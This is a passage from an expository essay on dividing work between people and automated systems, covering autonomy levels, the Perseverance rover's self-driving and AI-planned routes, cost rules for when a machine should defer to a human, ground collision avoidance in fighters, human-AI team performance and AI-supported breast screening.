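| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can offer level 2 on country roads and level 3 in motorway traffic jams. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. Sifakis included an older, informal version of the levels that gives a robotic taxi as an example of level 5, but under the 2021 edition, a driverless taxi confined to one city is level 4.

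The SAE level indicates whether people in the vehicle must watch the road and whether they must be ready to take over, not how difficult the driving is. A shuttle that drives slowly around a car park with nobody aboard may be level 4, while a car that steers itself across a continent under a driver's supervision is level 2.

### Two carts that no level can rank

Sifakis's five functions give only a partial order, so they leave some pairs of carts unranked. Each design's profile has a 1 for every machine-empowered function and a 0 for every human-assisted one. Profile A is at least as autonomous as profile B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every function i, and A outranks B if the two profiles also differ.

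The invented hospital's carts could be designed in two ways. In both, the cart keeps its own map, a pharmacist ranks the deliveries, and an engineer revises the estimates. In design 1, the cart recognises what is in its way and an operator picks the new route. In design 2, an operator identifies the obstacle from a picture and the cart works out the new route.

| | Perception | Reflection | Goal management | Planning | Self-adaptation |
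|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Design 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Design 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Design 1 is ahead of design 2 in perception but behind it in planning, so neither outranks the other. Design 3 outranks both because its cart handles both perception and planning. If a salesman counted the machine-empowered functions, designs 1 and 2 would each score two out of five, and the hospital might conclude that they were interchangeable.

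The two designs would make very different demands on staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that the carts need a new route 36 times a day and that an operator takes 40 seconds to choose one. Design 1 then takes 24 minutes of an operator's day. If the carts meet 240 objects a day and an operator takes 5 seconds to name each, design 2 takes 20 minutes but interrupts the operator almost seven times as often. Design 1 needs an operator who knows the building, whereas design 2 only needs someone who can recognise things in pictures, so the hospital could buy that service from a company in another city.

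Many pairs of designs cannot be ranked by autonomy. If each of five functions is assigned to either a person (0) or a machine (1), there are 32 possible profiles and 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of different profiles. Design A is at least as autonomous as design B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every function. Three of the four possible combinations of aᵢ and bᵢ meet this condition for a given function, so 3⁵ = 243 ordered pairs meet it for all five. Excluding the 32 that pair a profile with itself, 211 pairs can be ranked. In the other 285, or 57%, each design automates at least one function that the other leaves to a person.

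A single ladder avoids ties by fixing the order in which functions pass to the machine. Five functions can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and each ladder includes only 6 of the 32 profiles. This limit matters little when all manufacturers automate functions in much the same order, as carmakers have largely done, starting with speed and steering. Hospital carts, drones and office software have no such agreed order. Even where designs can be ranked, the ranking shows only which one needs less human help, so Design 3 may still be the worst of the three if its perception is poor.

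### Perseverance: what Earth decides and what Mars decides

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, shows how work can be divided between people and a machine, and how that division has changed. Distance determines part of the division. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, gives a range of roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions.

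The division of decisions between a Mars rover and its operators depends on how quickly each decision is needed. When a signal takes 25 minutes to travel to Mars and back, an operator who approved every metre would need about seven days of unbroken contact to cover 412 metres. Perseverance drove that far in one Martian day in June 2025. A veto, as at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, would not help with steering either, because it would arrive long after the rover had hit a rock. But the delay hardly affects a decision that can wait until the next day, such as which hill to visit, so people can make it.

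| Function | On Mars | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The rover measures the shape of the ground from pairs of images | Planners and scientists study images from the rover and from orbit |
| Reflection | It maps hazards and tracks its own position | Planners mark zones that the rover must keep out of |
| Goal management | Software can pick rocks to examine, using scientists' criteria | Scientists choose destinations and samples |
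| Planning | It plots a course between waypoints and adjusts the day's schedule | Planners choose the waypoints and the day's activities |
| Self-adaptation | Very little | Engineers change the safety limits and the software |

Every function appears in both columns, so a profile of ones and zeros is too coarse for the rover. In particular, people and the rover divide planning by distance. People set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover finds its way between them.

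Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, and its self-driving software, AutoNav, evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity (NASA JPL, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*). The rover chose its own path for a smaller share of the distance. Up to December 2025, it covered 75% of the distance in the mode in which it steers round hazards itself and 23% in a mode in which it follows the path sent from Earth (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*).

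Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, count a drive as autonomous if the rover mapped the terrain, even if it ignored the map and followed a path planned on Earth. By September 2024, the rover had driven 75.1% of its distance in a mode that avoids hazards, 0.6% in a mode that stops at them, and 15.3% on paths planned on Earth with mapping switched on, for a total of 91.0%. So it mapped the terrain over about nine-tenths of the distance and chose its own path over about three-quarters.

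Better hardware made the higher share possible. A second computer processes the images in milliseconds while the rover is moving, so autonomous driving adds little time. According to Maimone and colleagues, up to December 2025 the rover averaged 93 metres an hour when avoiding hazards itself and 82 when following a path planned on Earth. The comparison is rough because planners choose the mode to suit the terrain.

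For two months in 2024, planners on Earth took over more of the driving. The rover had entered rocky, sloping ground where AutoNav, which engineers had limited to tilts of 16 degrees, could find no acceptable path. The planners directed the rover only as far as they could safely see each sol. Verma and colleagues report that these 35 drives averaged 43 metres a sol, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav. The gap overstates AutoNav's advantage, because people were driving on the ground where it had failed. Engineers later changed the software and raised the tilt limit, after simulations suggested that a higher limit was safe.

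Some of the Perseverance rover's scheduling has moved from people to the machine. For more than two years after landing, the rover carried out its activities at times that people had set in advance. Since October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has adjusted those times as the rover works, based on conditions and how long each activity takes, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

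In February 2026 the rover also began correcting its own position on an orbital map. It compares its images with the map at least twice and accepts a position only if two results agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres. It must repeat the comparison because the processor it uses has faulty memory. On the first full run, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

Scientists and software also share the targeting. Software called AEGIS can select rocks for the rover's laser instrument as soon as a drive ends, without waiting for scientists to see the pictures, and a poor choice wastes only one measurement. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Curiosity* (Francis et al., 2017) reports that in tests of an earlier installation on the Curiosity rover, the software hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% for aiming blind.

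People keep the riskier decisions, including which rocks to drill. In March 2025 engineers noted that a rock called Great Mountain was more uneven than their guidelines for the drill allowed. The science team wanted it badly enough to accept the risk, but the drill slipped and stopped before it made a usable patch. In July the team tried a small rock that engineers expected to rotate. It slid under the drill, but the team still got a surface worth studying. In both cases people weighed scientific value against the days they might lose, and neither decision was urgent.

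The newest change is that an AI model can choose the waypoints. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had generated on Earth from orbital images and slope data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says the route was created without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The drivers divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor after ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples more clearly.

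By Sifakis's definition, long-range planning was still human-assisted, because people corrected the result. It was close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, in which the machine proposes and people approve. The rover became no more autonomous, since the model ran on Earth. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimated the method would halve planning time, but two drives are little evidence and the company has an interest in the result. In October 2026, NASA JPL still said that planners on Earth selected the waypoints, so the method doesn't seem to have become routine.

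### Why tasks do not swap cleanly

All these schemes start from the question of who does what. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this is the wrong place to start. (MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for Fitts's list.) They reject the assumption that a designer can give a person's work to a machine without changing anything else, which they call the substitution myth. In their view, automation changes the work that remains and creates new tasks, such as setting the machine up, following what it is doing and noticing when it has gone wrong. New human weaknesses appear with these tasks. On this view, a designer should ask how people and machines will coordinate, and a table of who does what gives little help in answering that question.

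On its record drive, for example, Perseverance steered itself for 403 of the 412 metres, replacing nearly all human steering. Maimone and colleagues still credit the operations team with making the drive possible. The team worked out how early the motors would be warm enough to start. They allowed for the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of the cameras, and they timed a mid-drive check of the rover's orientation so that it wouldn't have to stop and wait. None of this work would be needed if people steered the rover metre by metre.

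On another stretch, the ground was so featureless that the rover couldn't measure its own movement from images. Planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground looked firm. Although they no longer steered the rover, they had to understand the steering software well enough to overrule its safeguards. Up to 60 engineers look after the rover's driving, arm and drilling, so the share of distance driven autonomously is a poor measure of how much human work remains.

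*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extends the criticism to levels. The myths it lists include the claims that autonomy has a single dimension, that levels give a sound scientific basis for planning research, and that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together. A machine that copes alone in one setting may need help in another, as AutoNav did in 2024, so a level of autonomy is not a property of the machine alone. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had already advised the military to stop using levels and instead decide how to divide particular tasks.

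Sifakis's profile addresses the objection to a single dimension but not the objection about substitution. It labels the five functions separately, although they depend on each other in operation. If the operator in design 2 types "bed", the cart's route planner still lacks information it needs about whether the bed is about to move. A designer who moved perception from the cart to the operator without changing the information they exchange would have a worse cart than either column of the table suggests.

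### Designing for interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method that starts with the ways people and machines depend on each other. The designer breaks a task into the capacities it requires and grades whether the performer can provide each one reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all. The designer then grades everyone who might help, according to whether their help is essential, makes the result more reliable, or only makes the work quicker.

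These dependencies determine what the interface has to provide. Johnson and colleagues group the requirements under three headings. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the others' state, predictability means each can anticipate what the others will do, and directability means each can influence the others' behaviour. For the invented hospital's carts, the analysis might begin like this.

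| Capacity | The cart alone | What a person can add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an obstacle | Reliable | Nothing | Nothing further |
| Recognise a patient under a sheet | Unreliable | An operator can check | A picture sent when the cart's confidence is low |
| Know whether a bed is about to move | Unable | The porter knows | A button on the bed that signals the cart |
| Choose another route | Reliable | An operator may know of a crowd there | A way to close a corridor on the cart's map |
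| Pass a visitor | Unreliable | The visitor can step aside | Lights that show where the cart will turn |

The choice between designs 1 and 2 now looks artificial. The cart can recognise most objects and request help with a few, and it can plan routes while an operator occasionally closes a corridor. The analysis also includes the porter and the visitor, whom a division between "machine" and "operator" leaves out. Perseverance's keep-out zones similarly let planners influence a path that the rover still chooses.

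Johnson's team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, used the method to prepare for DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. Contestants controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a deliberately restricted connection, and the team finished first. The result shows that the method can support a very good system, but not how much of the success was due to the method and how much to the skill of the people using it. The analysis is also laborious, since each extra task or helper adds combinations to examine. And it identifies where help would be useful, but not whether the help is worth providing, which for the button on the bed depends on whether porters will press it.

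### The case for keeping levels

Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of a situation, replied to the critics in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). She argues that designers must decide which functions to automate and how far, whatever they call this decision. Good communication between operator and machine also matters, but designers still have to make that decision. Levels of automation also let researchers compare different arrangements, and experiments have linked the degree of automation to how well operators cope when the automation fails.

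A level of automation can describe the separate functions in a task instead of rating the whole machine with one crude number. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task*, built ten levels from four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both. Kaber (2018), in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling*, accepts that such frameworks rest on assumptions that need more testing. He wants better models for predicting how people and automation will perform together, but he doesn't think researchers should discard the frameworks in the meantime.

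The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Design 2 fails if the cart and operator exchange the wrong information, as Dekker and Woods would predict, but the hospital can't specify that exchange until it has some idea of whether the cart or the operator will recognise the bed. The hospital could sensibly start with a profile, use an interdependence analysis to find what the profile leaves out, and change the profile if the analysis reveals a better arrangement.

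Levels of automation are easiest to justify when many people need the same short answer. A driver needs to know whether to watch the road, and a legislator may need a category that covers hundreds of car models. SAE's level number works for both, as long as nobody takes a higher number to mean a better car. The hospital has little use for such a number because it is buying one fleet for one building, and it can ask the supplier what a cart does when it meets a bed.

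## Calculating when the machine should act alone and when it should ask

A machine can be given a function without having to perform it alone every time. A cart that usually recognises the right ward could still call an operator when it is unsure. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, Sifakis offered a general test for such decisions. It compares the system's trustworthiness (the degree to which it behaves as expected despite errors, failures, misuse and attack) with the task's criticality (how severe the consequences of an error would be). Both run from 0 to 1, and the diagonal on a graph of one against the other is the "automation frontier". People can trust the system with the task if its trustworthiness at least matches the criticality. Otherwise, they should rely on a person.

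In slides from 2019, Sifakis lists train driving, aircraft landing and anti-lock brakes among the tasks that machines already perform, and nursing and teaching among those that people keep. He expects people and machines to share others, including car driving, brain surgery and radiological diagnosis.

The numbers for this calculation are hard to find. In civil aviation, a manufacturer seeking certification must argue that the chance of a failure is about 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight, but most tasks have no comparable figure. Sifakis and Harel doubt that engineers will be able to show that autonomous systems are as reliable as aircraft. Sifakis adds that people apply the frontier unevenly because they forgive human error more readily than machine failure.

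The test also leaves out how often the person would be wrong and how much is lost by asking them. Even if a task is too critical for the machine, that doesn't justify giving it to a person who would do it worse.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the machine errs in the case in front of it, q the chance that the operator errs in the same case, L the loss from an error, and h the cost of asking, which includes the operator's time and the interruption. If the machine acts alone, the average loss is pL. If it asks, the average loss is qL + h. It should therefore ask when

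(p − q)L > h,

which is the same as p > q + h/L.

Suppose one of the invented hospital's carts reaches a ward door where a poster covers half the sign. It can unlock its drawer for the nurse or send a picture to an operator. The figures are also invented. The cart has a 1% chance of error, the operator is wrong 0.2% of the time, and each question costs $2. Delivering an urgent antibiotic to the wrong ward costs the hospital $2,000 in delay and extra treatment, while a misdirected refill costs $50.

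| Delivery | L | Average cost of acting alone | Average cost of asking | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent antibiotic | $2,000 | $20.00 | $6.00 | 0.3% |
| Routine refill | $50 | $0.50 | $2.10 | 4.2% |

The cart should ask about the antibiotic but handle the refill without asking, even though its confidence is the same in both cases. A single confidence threshold for the whole fleet would therefore be wrong for one of the two tasks.

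If p is no greater than q, the cart should never ask, however large L is. This is the clearest difference between the rule and Sifakis's test. Under the rule, asking can also be the better choice even when neither choice is good. A question about the antibiotic costs $6, of which $4 comes from the operator's mistakes. A hospital that finds this too high should look for another option, such as a barcode on the door.

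The operator's error rate must be measured on the cases the cart refers to them, which are harder than average because, for example, the poster hides the sign from the operator too. If operators are wrong about 1.5% of covered signs, the threshold for asking rises from 0.3% to 1.6% for the antibiotic, so the cart with a 1% chance of error should proceed without asking.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

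C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived a rule of this kind in 1957 and developed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine either names a character or rejects it, leaving it for someone else. If a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of L and a rejection has a penalty of k, the machine should reject whenever its chance of error is above k/L. Setting k = h + qL gives the asking rule.

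Chow's analysis also shows that a case exactly at the threshold has a chance of error equal to the threshold. If the carts asked about 1,000 more antibiotic deliveries at the 0.3% threshold, they would avoid three errors, but the operators would make two. The hospital would save $2,000 by preventing one error and spend $2,000 on the questions, so asking about deliveries below the threshold would cost more than it saved.

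Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, but operators are better at some cases than others. Methods called "learning to defer" try to learn which. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a classifier to take account of the strengths and weaknesses of the person who would receive its difficult cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "ask the expert" as one more answer the classifier could give. With enough data and a flexible enough model, their training method leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right.

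Suppose a cart misjudges 5% of covered signs and 5% of unfamiliar objects, while operators misjudge 6% of the signs and 0.5% of the objects. If the hospital used one rejection cost for both, the cart would treat them alike, whereas a cart that had learned to defer would ask only about the objects, because operators are more accurate than the cart only on those.

To learn this, the cart needs records of what operators decided in the same cases, including cases they would not normally see. The records also go out of date when the hospital changes its cameras or its staff.

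Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested deferral on medical images in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, takes the score from an existing diagnostic AI and learns from past cases when to accept it and when to defer to a clinician. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the test used clinicians' past decisions, so it couldn't show how people perform when a machine sends them only the difficult cases.

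### When the machine misjudges its own errors

All these rules depend on the machine's estimate of p, and a classifier's confidence may be a poor estimate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the accurate image classifiers of the time were often overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. Adjusting a single number, using data kept back from training, removed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

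For the antibiotic, underestimating the chance of error costs more than overestimating it. If the cart's real chance of error is 1% but it estimates 0.2%, it acts alone, and the hospital loses $20 on average instead of $6. If the real chance is 0.1% but the cart estimates 1%, it asks unnecessarily, and the hospital loses $6 instead of $2. A hospital that doesn't yet trust the cart's estimates should therefore set the threshold for critical deliveries below 0.3%.

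Correcting a system's confidence on familiar cases doesn't help much with unfamiliar ones. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A person knows that traffic lights don't hang in the sky, but a system without that knowledge may not detect any reason to ask. The same problem arises when the cart drives to a ward whose patients moved upstairs overnight.

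One remedy, as with a script that fails silently, is to check a random sample of the cases in which the machine is confident. If the invented hospital checked 1% of its 1,200 daily trips, it would pay for 12 extra questions, or $24 a day. If the carts were wrong on 1% of these trips, the sample would include an error about once every eight days.

### What a reviewer is worth

The calculations so far assume that the operator decides independently. In many systems, the operator instead approves or refuses what the machine proposes. The value of this review depends on the share of errors the operator catches. If 1% of the machine's actions are wrong, an operator who catches 90% of the errors reduces the rate to 0.1%, while one who catches 20% reduces it only to 0.8%. Operators can miss many errors, partly because errors are rare and attention fades.

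Reviewers also refuse actions that were correct. Suppose both reviewers refuse 2% of these. Over 10,000 actions, the results would be as follows.

| | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions before review | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong actions after review | 10 | 80 |
| Correct actions refused | 198 | 198 |
| Correct actions refused for each error caught | 2.2 | 9.9 |

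Let c be the share of errors caught, f the share of correct actions refused, and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

pcL > h + (1 − p)fR.

If a wrong refusal costs the hospital $30, review costs about $2.59 per action. For antibiotics, the careful reviewer prevents losses of $18 per action and the careless one $4, so even the careless one is worth having. A reviewer who catches 13% of errors would break even. For refills, the two reviewers prevent losses of $0.45 and $0.10 per action, so the hospital should not pay for either.

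A reviewer's error rate also depends on the machine's. If we ignore wrong refusals, the chance that an error gets past the reviewer is q = p(1 − c), which is 0.8% for the careless reviewer. The hospital would be wrong to use 0.2% in the asking rule just because its operators achieve that error rate when they work without a suggestion.

### Deciding when there is little time

An answer is useful only if it arrives in time. Let s be the chance that the operator answers soon enough and N the loss if nobody acts. The average loss from asking is then h + sqL + (1 − s)N. N is small for a cart that can stand in a corridor for a minute with little harm, but for an aircraft flying towards a hill, N is the loss of the aircraft and everyone in it.

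*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares how much time different warnings allow. An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A car's collision warning may leave only a few seconds, and the driver may have had no training.

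An operator can respond promptly to a warning and still miss a step. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 reacted to a ground warning by pulling up and applying full thrust, but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the automation could reasonably have retracted the brakes without an order, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. He thinks a machine may take such life-saving actions if the operator has approved them beforehand.

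Inagaki's main example is the aborted take-off. V₁ is the last speed at which the crew can begin to stop. If an engine fails below V₁, they should stop. If it fails at or above V₁, they should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the crew may have only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start braking. At 145 knots, the aircraft covers about 75 metres every second.

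Inagaki calculated the expected loss if the pilot decides how to respond to an engine alert and if the computer decides. In his model, the alert may be false. The pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or be unable to tell whether it is true, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. Wrong decisions and late ones both cause losses, which depend on the situation.

Whether the pilot or the computer should decide depends on the aircraft's speed. Well below V₁, the pilot should decide, because stopping is fairly safe and the pilot has time to consider things that the engine sensor can't detect. Close to V₁, if the pilot might hesitate, the computer should decide, because a pilot who hesitates before braking will brake too late. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the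 decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

He also criticized the usual "Engine failure" warning. It means "stop" before the aircraft reaches V₁ and "go" afterward, so the pilot has to interpret it while the speed is changing. A display reading "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. But in an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

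SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* notes that stopping becomes riskier as the speed approaches V₁, and OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites a study in which almost half of high-speed aborted take-offs were the wrong decision. But this doesn't show that a computer would do better. Pilots abort some take-offs because they suspect the aircraft cannot fly, which an engine sensor can neither confirm nor rule out. Inagaki's proof applies to his model, and the speed at which authority should shift between pilot and computer depends on error rates and losses that somebody has to estimate for each type of aircraft.

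### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In fighter aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) already takes control when the pilot doesn't respond. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or been concentrating on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

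The system continually compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. As Inagaki describes it, the computer first warns the pilot to pull up and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond hard enough. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the computer then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

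The system waits until the last moment to intervene because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and earlier interventions would keep interrupting them. The U.S. Air Force requires that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. By then, a competent pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is likely to be necessary. In the asking rule, the warning serves as the question, and a pilot's failure to respond makes it much more likely that q is close to 1.

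Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force lost 34 F-16s in crashes of this kind, or about 2.6 a year, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. Before the system entered service, a test team flew it for 141 hours and recorded about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Installation began in September 2014. Two more F-16 pilots died in such crashes by the end of that year, and the system saved two others within its first four months.

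Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so one may be older. Both organisations helped develop the system, but some saves are hard to dispute. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness and his F-16 dived towards the ground until the computer began to roll it upright. He woke during the recovery and helped complete it.

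A count of saves doesn't include unnecessary activations, and the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is a developer's estimate. Still, the case for machine authority is unusually strong here because the computer has a narrow task and a good map, and the person it overrules may be unconscious. Few other decisions meet all these conditions, so the record is weak evidence for letting a computer overrule an alert operator about something the operator perceives better.

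### Whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone

Many designers keep a human operator because they believe a person and a machine together will outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this belief in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons.

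On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). People usually did better with AI than alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they often made the AI's results worse.

People and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably better at recognising when the AI is wrong, while those who are worse than the AI will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

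Combinations lost on average when the task was to choose among given options, and did significantly better when it was to create something, such as text or an image. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, and the average gain in those was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

These averages don't settle the hospital's question, because in most of the experiments people saw the AI's advice on every case and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average was positive but very uncertain. A cart that asks only when p is above a threshold is closer to those three, so the meta-analysis is better evidence against routine review than against selective asking.

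Later experiments with doctors had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on managing patients instead of diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about its score alone.

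Both trials used written cases and a model that is now old. As models improve, more tasks will probably fall into the group in which the AI is better alone, where adding a person did the most harm on average. But an average score weights all errors equally. If the person catches the few errors that would kill someone, the combination may still be worth using despite a lower score.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

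Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although most scans show no sign of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested giving the second reading only to the scans most likely to need it.

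Women in the trial received either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read. It never cleared a scan alone, but its score determined whether a second radiologist read the scan.

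*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading and no significant rise in false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that the radiologists were not just finding harmless cancers.

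The most recent results concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. They matter because a programme can find more cancers without finding the dangerous ones. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but not statistically significantly so. The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was at least acceptably close to double reading, not whether it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

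Double reading takes two readings per scan, so a 44% cut in workload leaves 1.12. About 12% of scans therefore had a second reader. In a Norwegian study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, these figures roughly imply that one in 28 scans with a score of 10 would show a cancer, compared with one in 1,400 of the rest. A second reading takes the same work in both groups, so it is far more worthwhile for scans with a score of 10.

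MASAI doesn't show that radiologists and AI together beat AI alone, because it had no AI-only group. It also can't separate the effect of using AI to choose who gets a second reader from the effect of using it to support radiologists' decisions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This kept the three judgements independent and improved on conventional reading, but it didn't reduce the number of first or second readings.

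The threshold in MASAI also depends on the software. In the Norwegian study, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so a programme that updates its software should recheck which scans need a second reader. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of these would have had a single reader.

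## Choosing the operator's role and checking that a person can fill it

A designer who decides that a person should take part in a task still has to specify what that person does while the machine works. A radiologist who reads a scan with software and a driver who watches a car steer itself are both "in the loop", but the driver has the harder job of staying alert through hours in which nothing happens and then acting within seconds. Companies often give people this job without checking that they can do it, and the evidence suggests that many can't.

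### Six roles for an operator

Most arrangements use one or more of six roles. Approving and vetoing correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

| Role | Attention needed | Information needed | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the machine's advice | Full attention to each case | The evidence as well as the advice | As long as the task allows |
| Approving each action | A fresh judgement every time | The proposal, its likely effects and any reasons against it | As long as the machine can wait |
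| Vetoing within a time limit | Somebody available for every countdown | The same as for approval, in a form that is quick to absorb | Less than the countdown |
| Answering requests | None between requests | A picture or summary that brings the person up to date | As long as the machine can wait |
| Monitoring and taking over | Constant | The whole situation and what the machine will do next | Often seconds |
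| Setting goals and reviewing results | None while the machine works | What actually happened, as well as the machine's log | Hours or days |

In the invented hospital, a computer might advise a pharmacist which ward a cart should serve first. The pharmacist keeps practising the decision and may have information the computer lacks, such as that a patient has just gone into surgery. If pharmacists follow bad suggestions about as often as good ones, they have stopped deciding and the role is failing.

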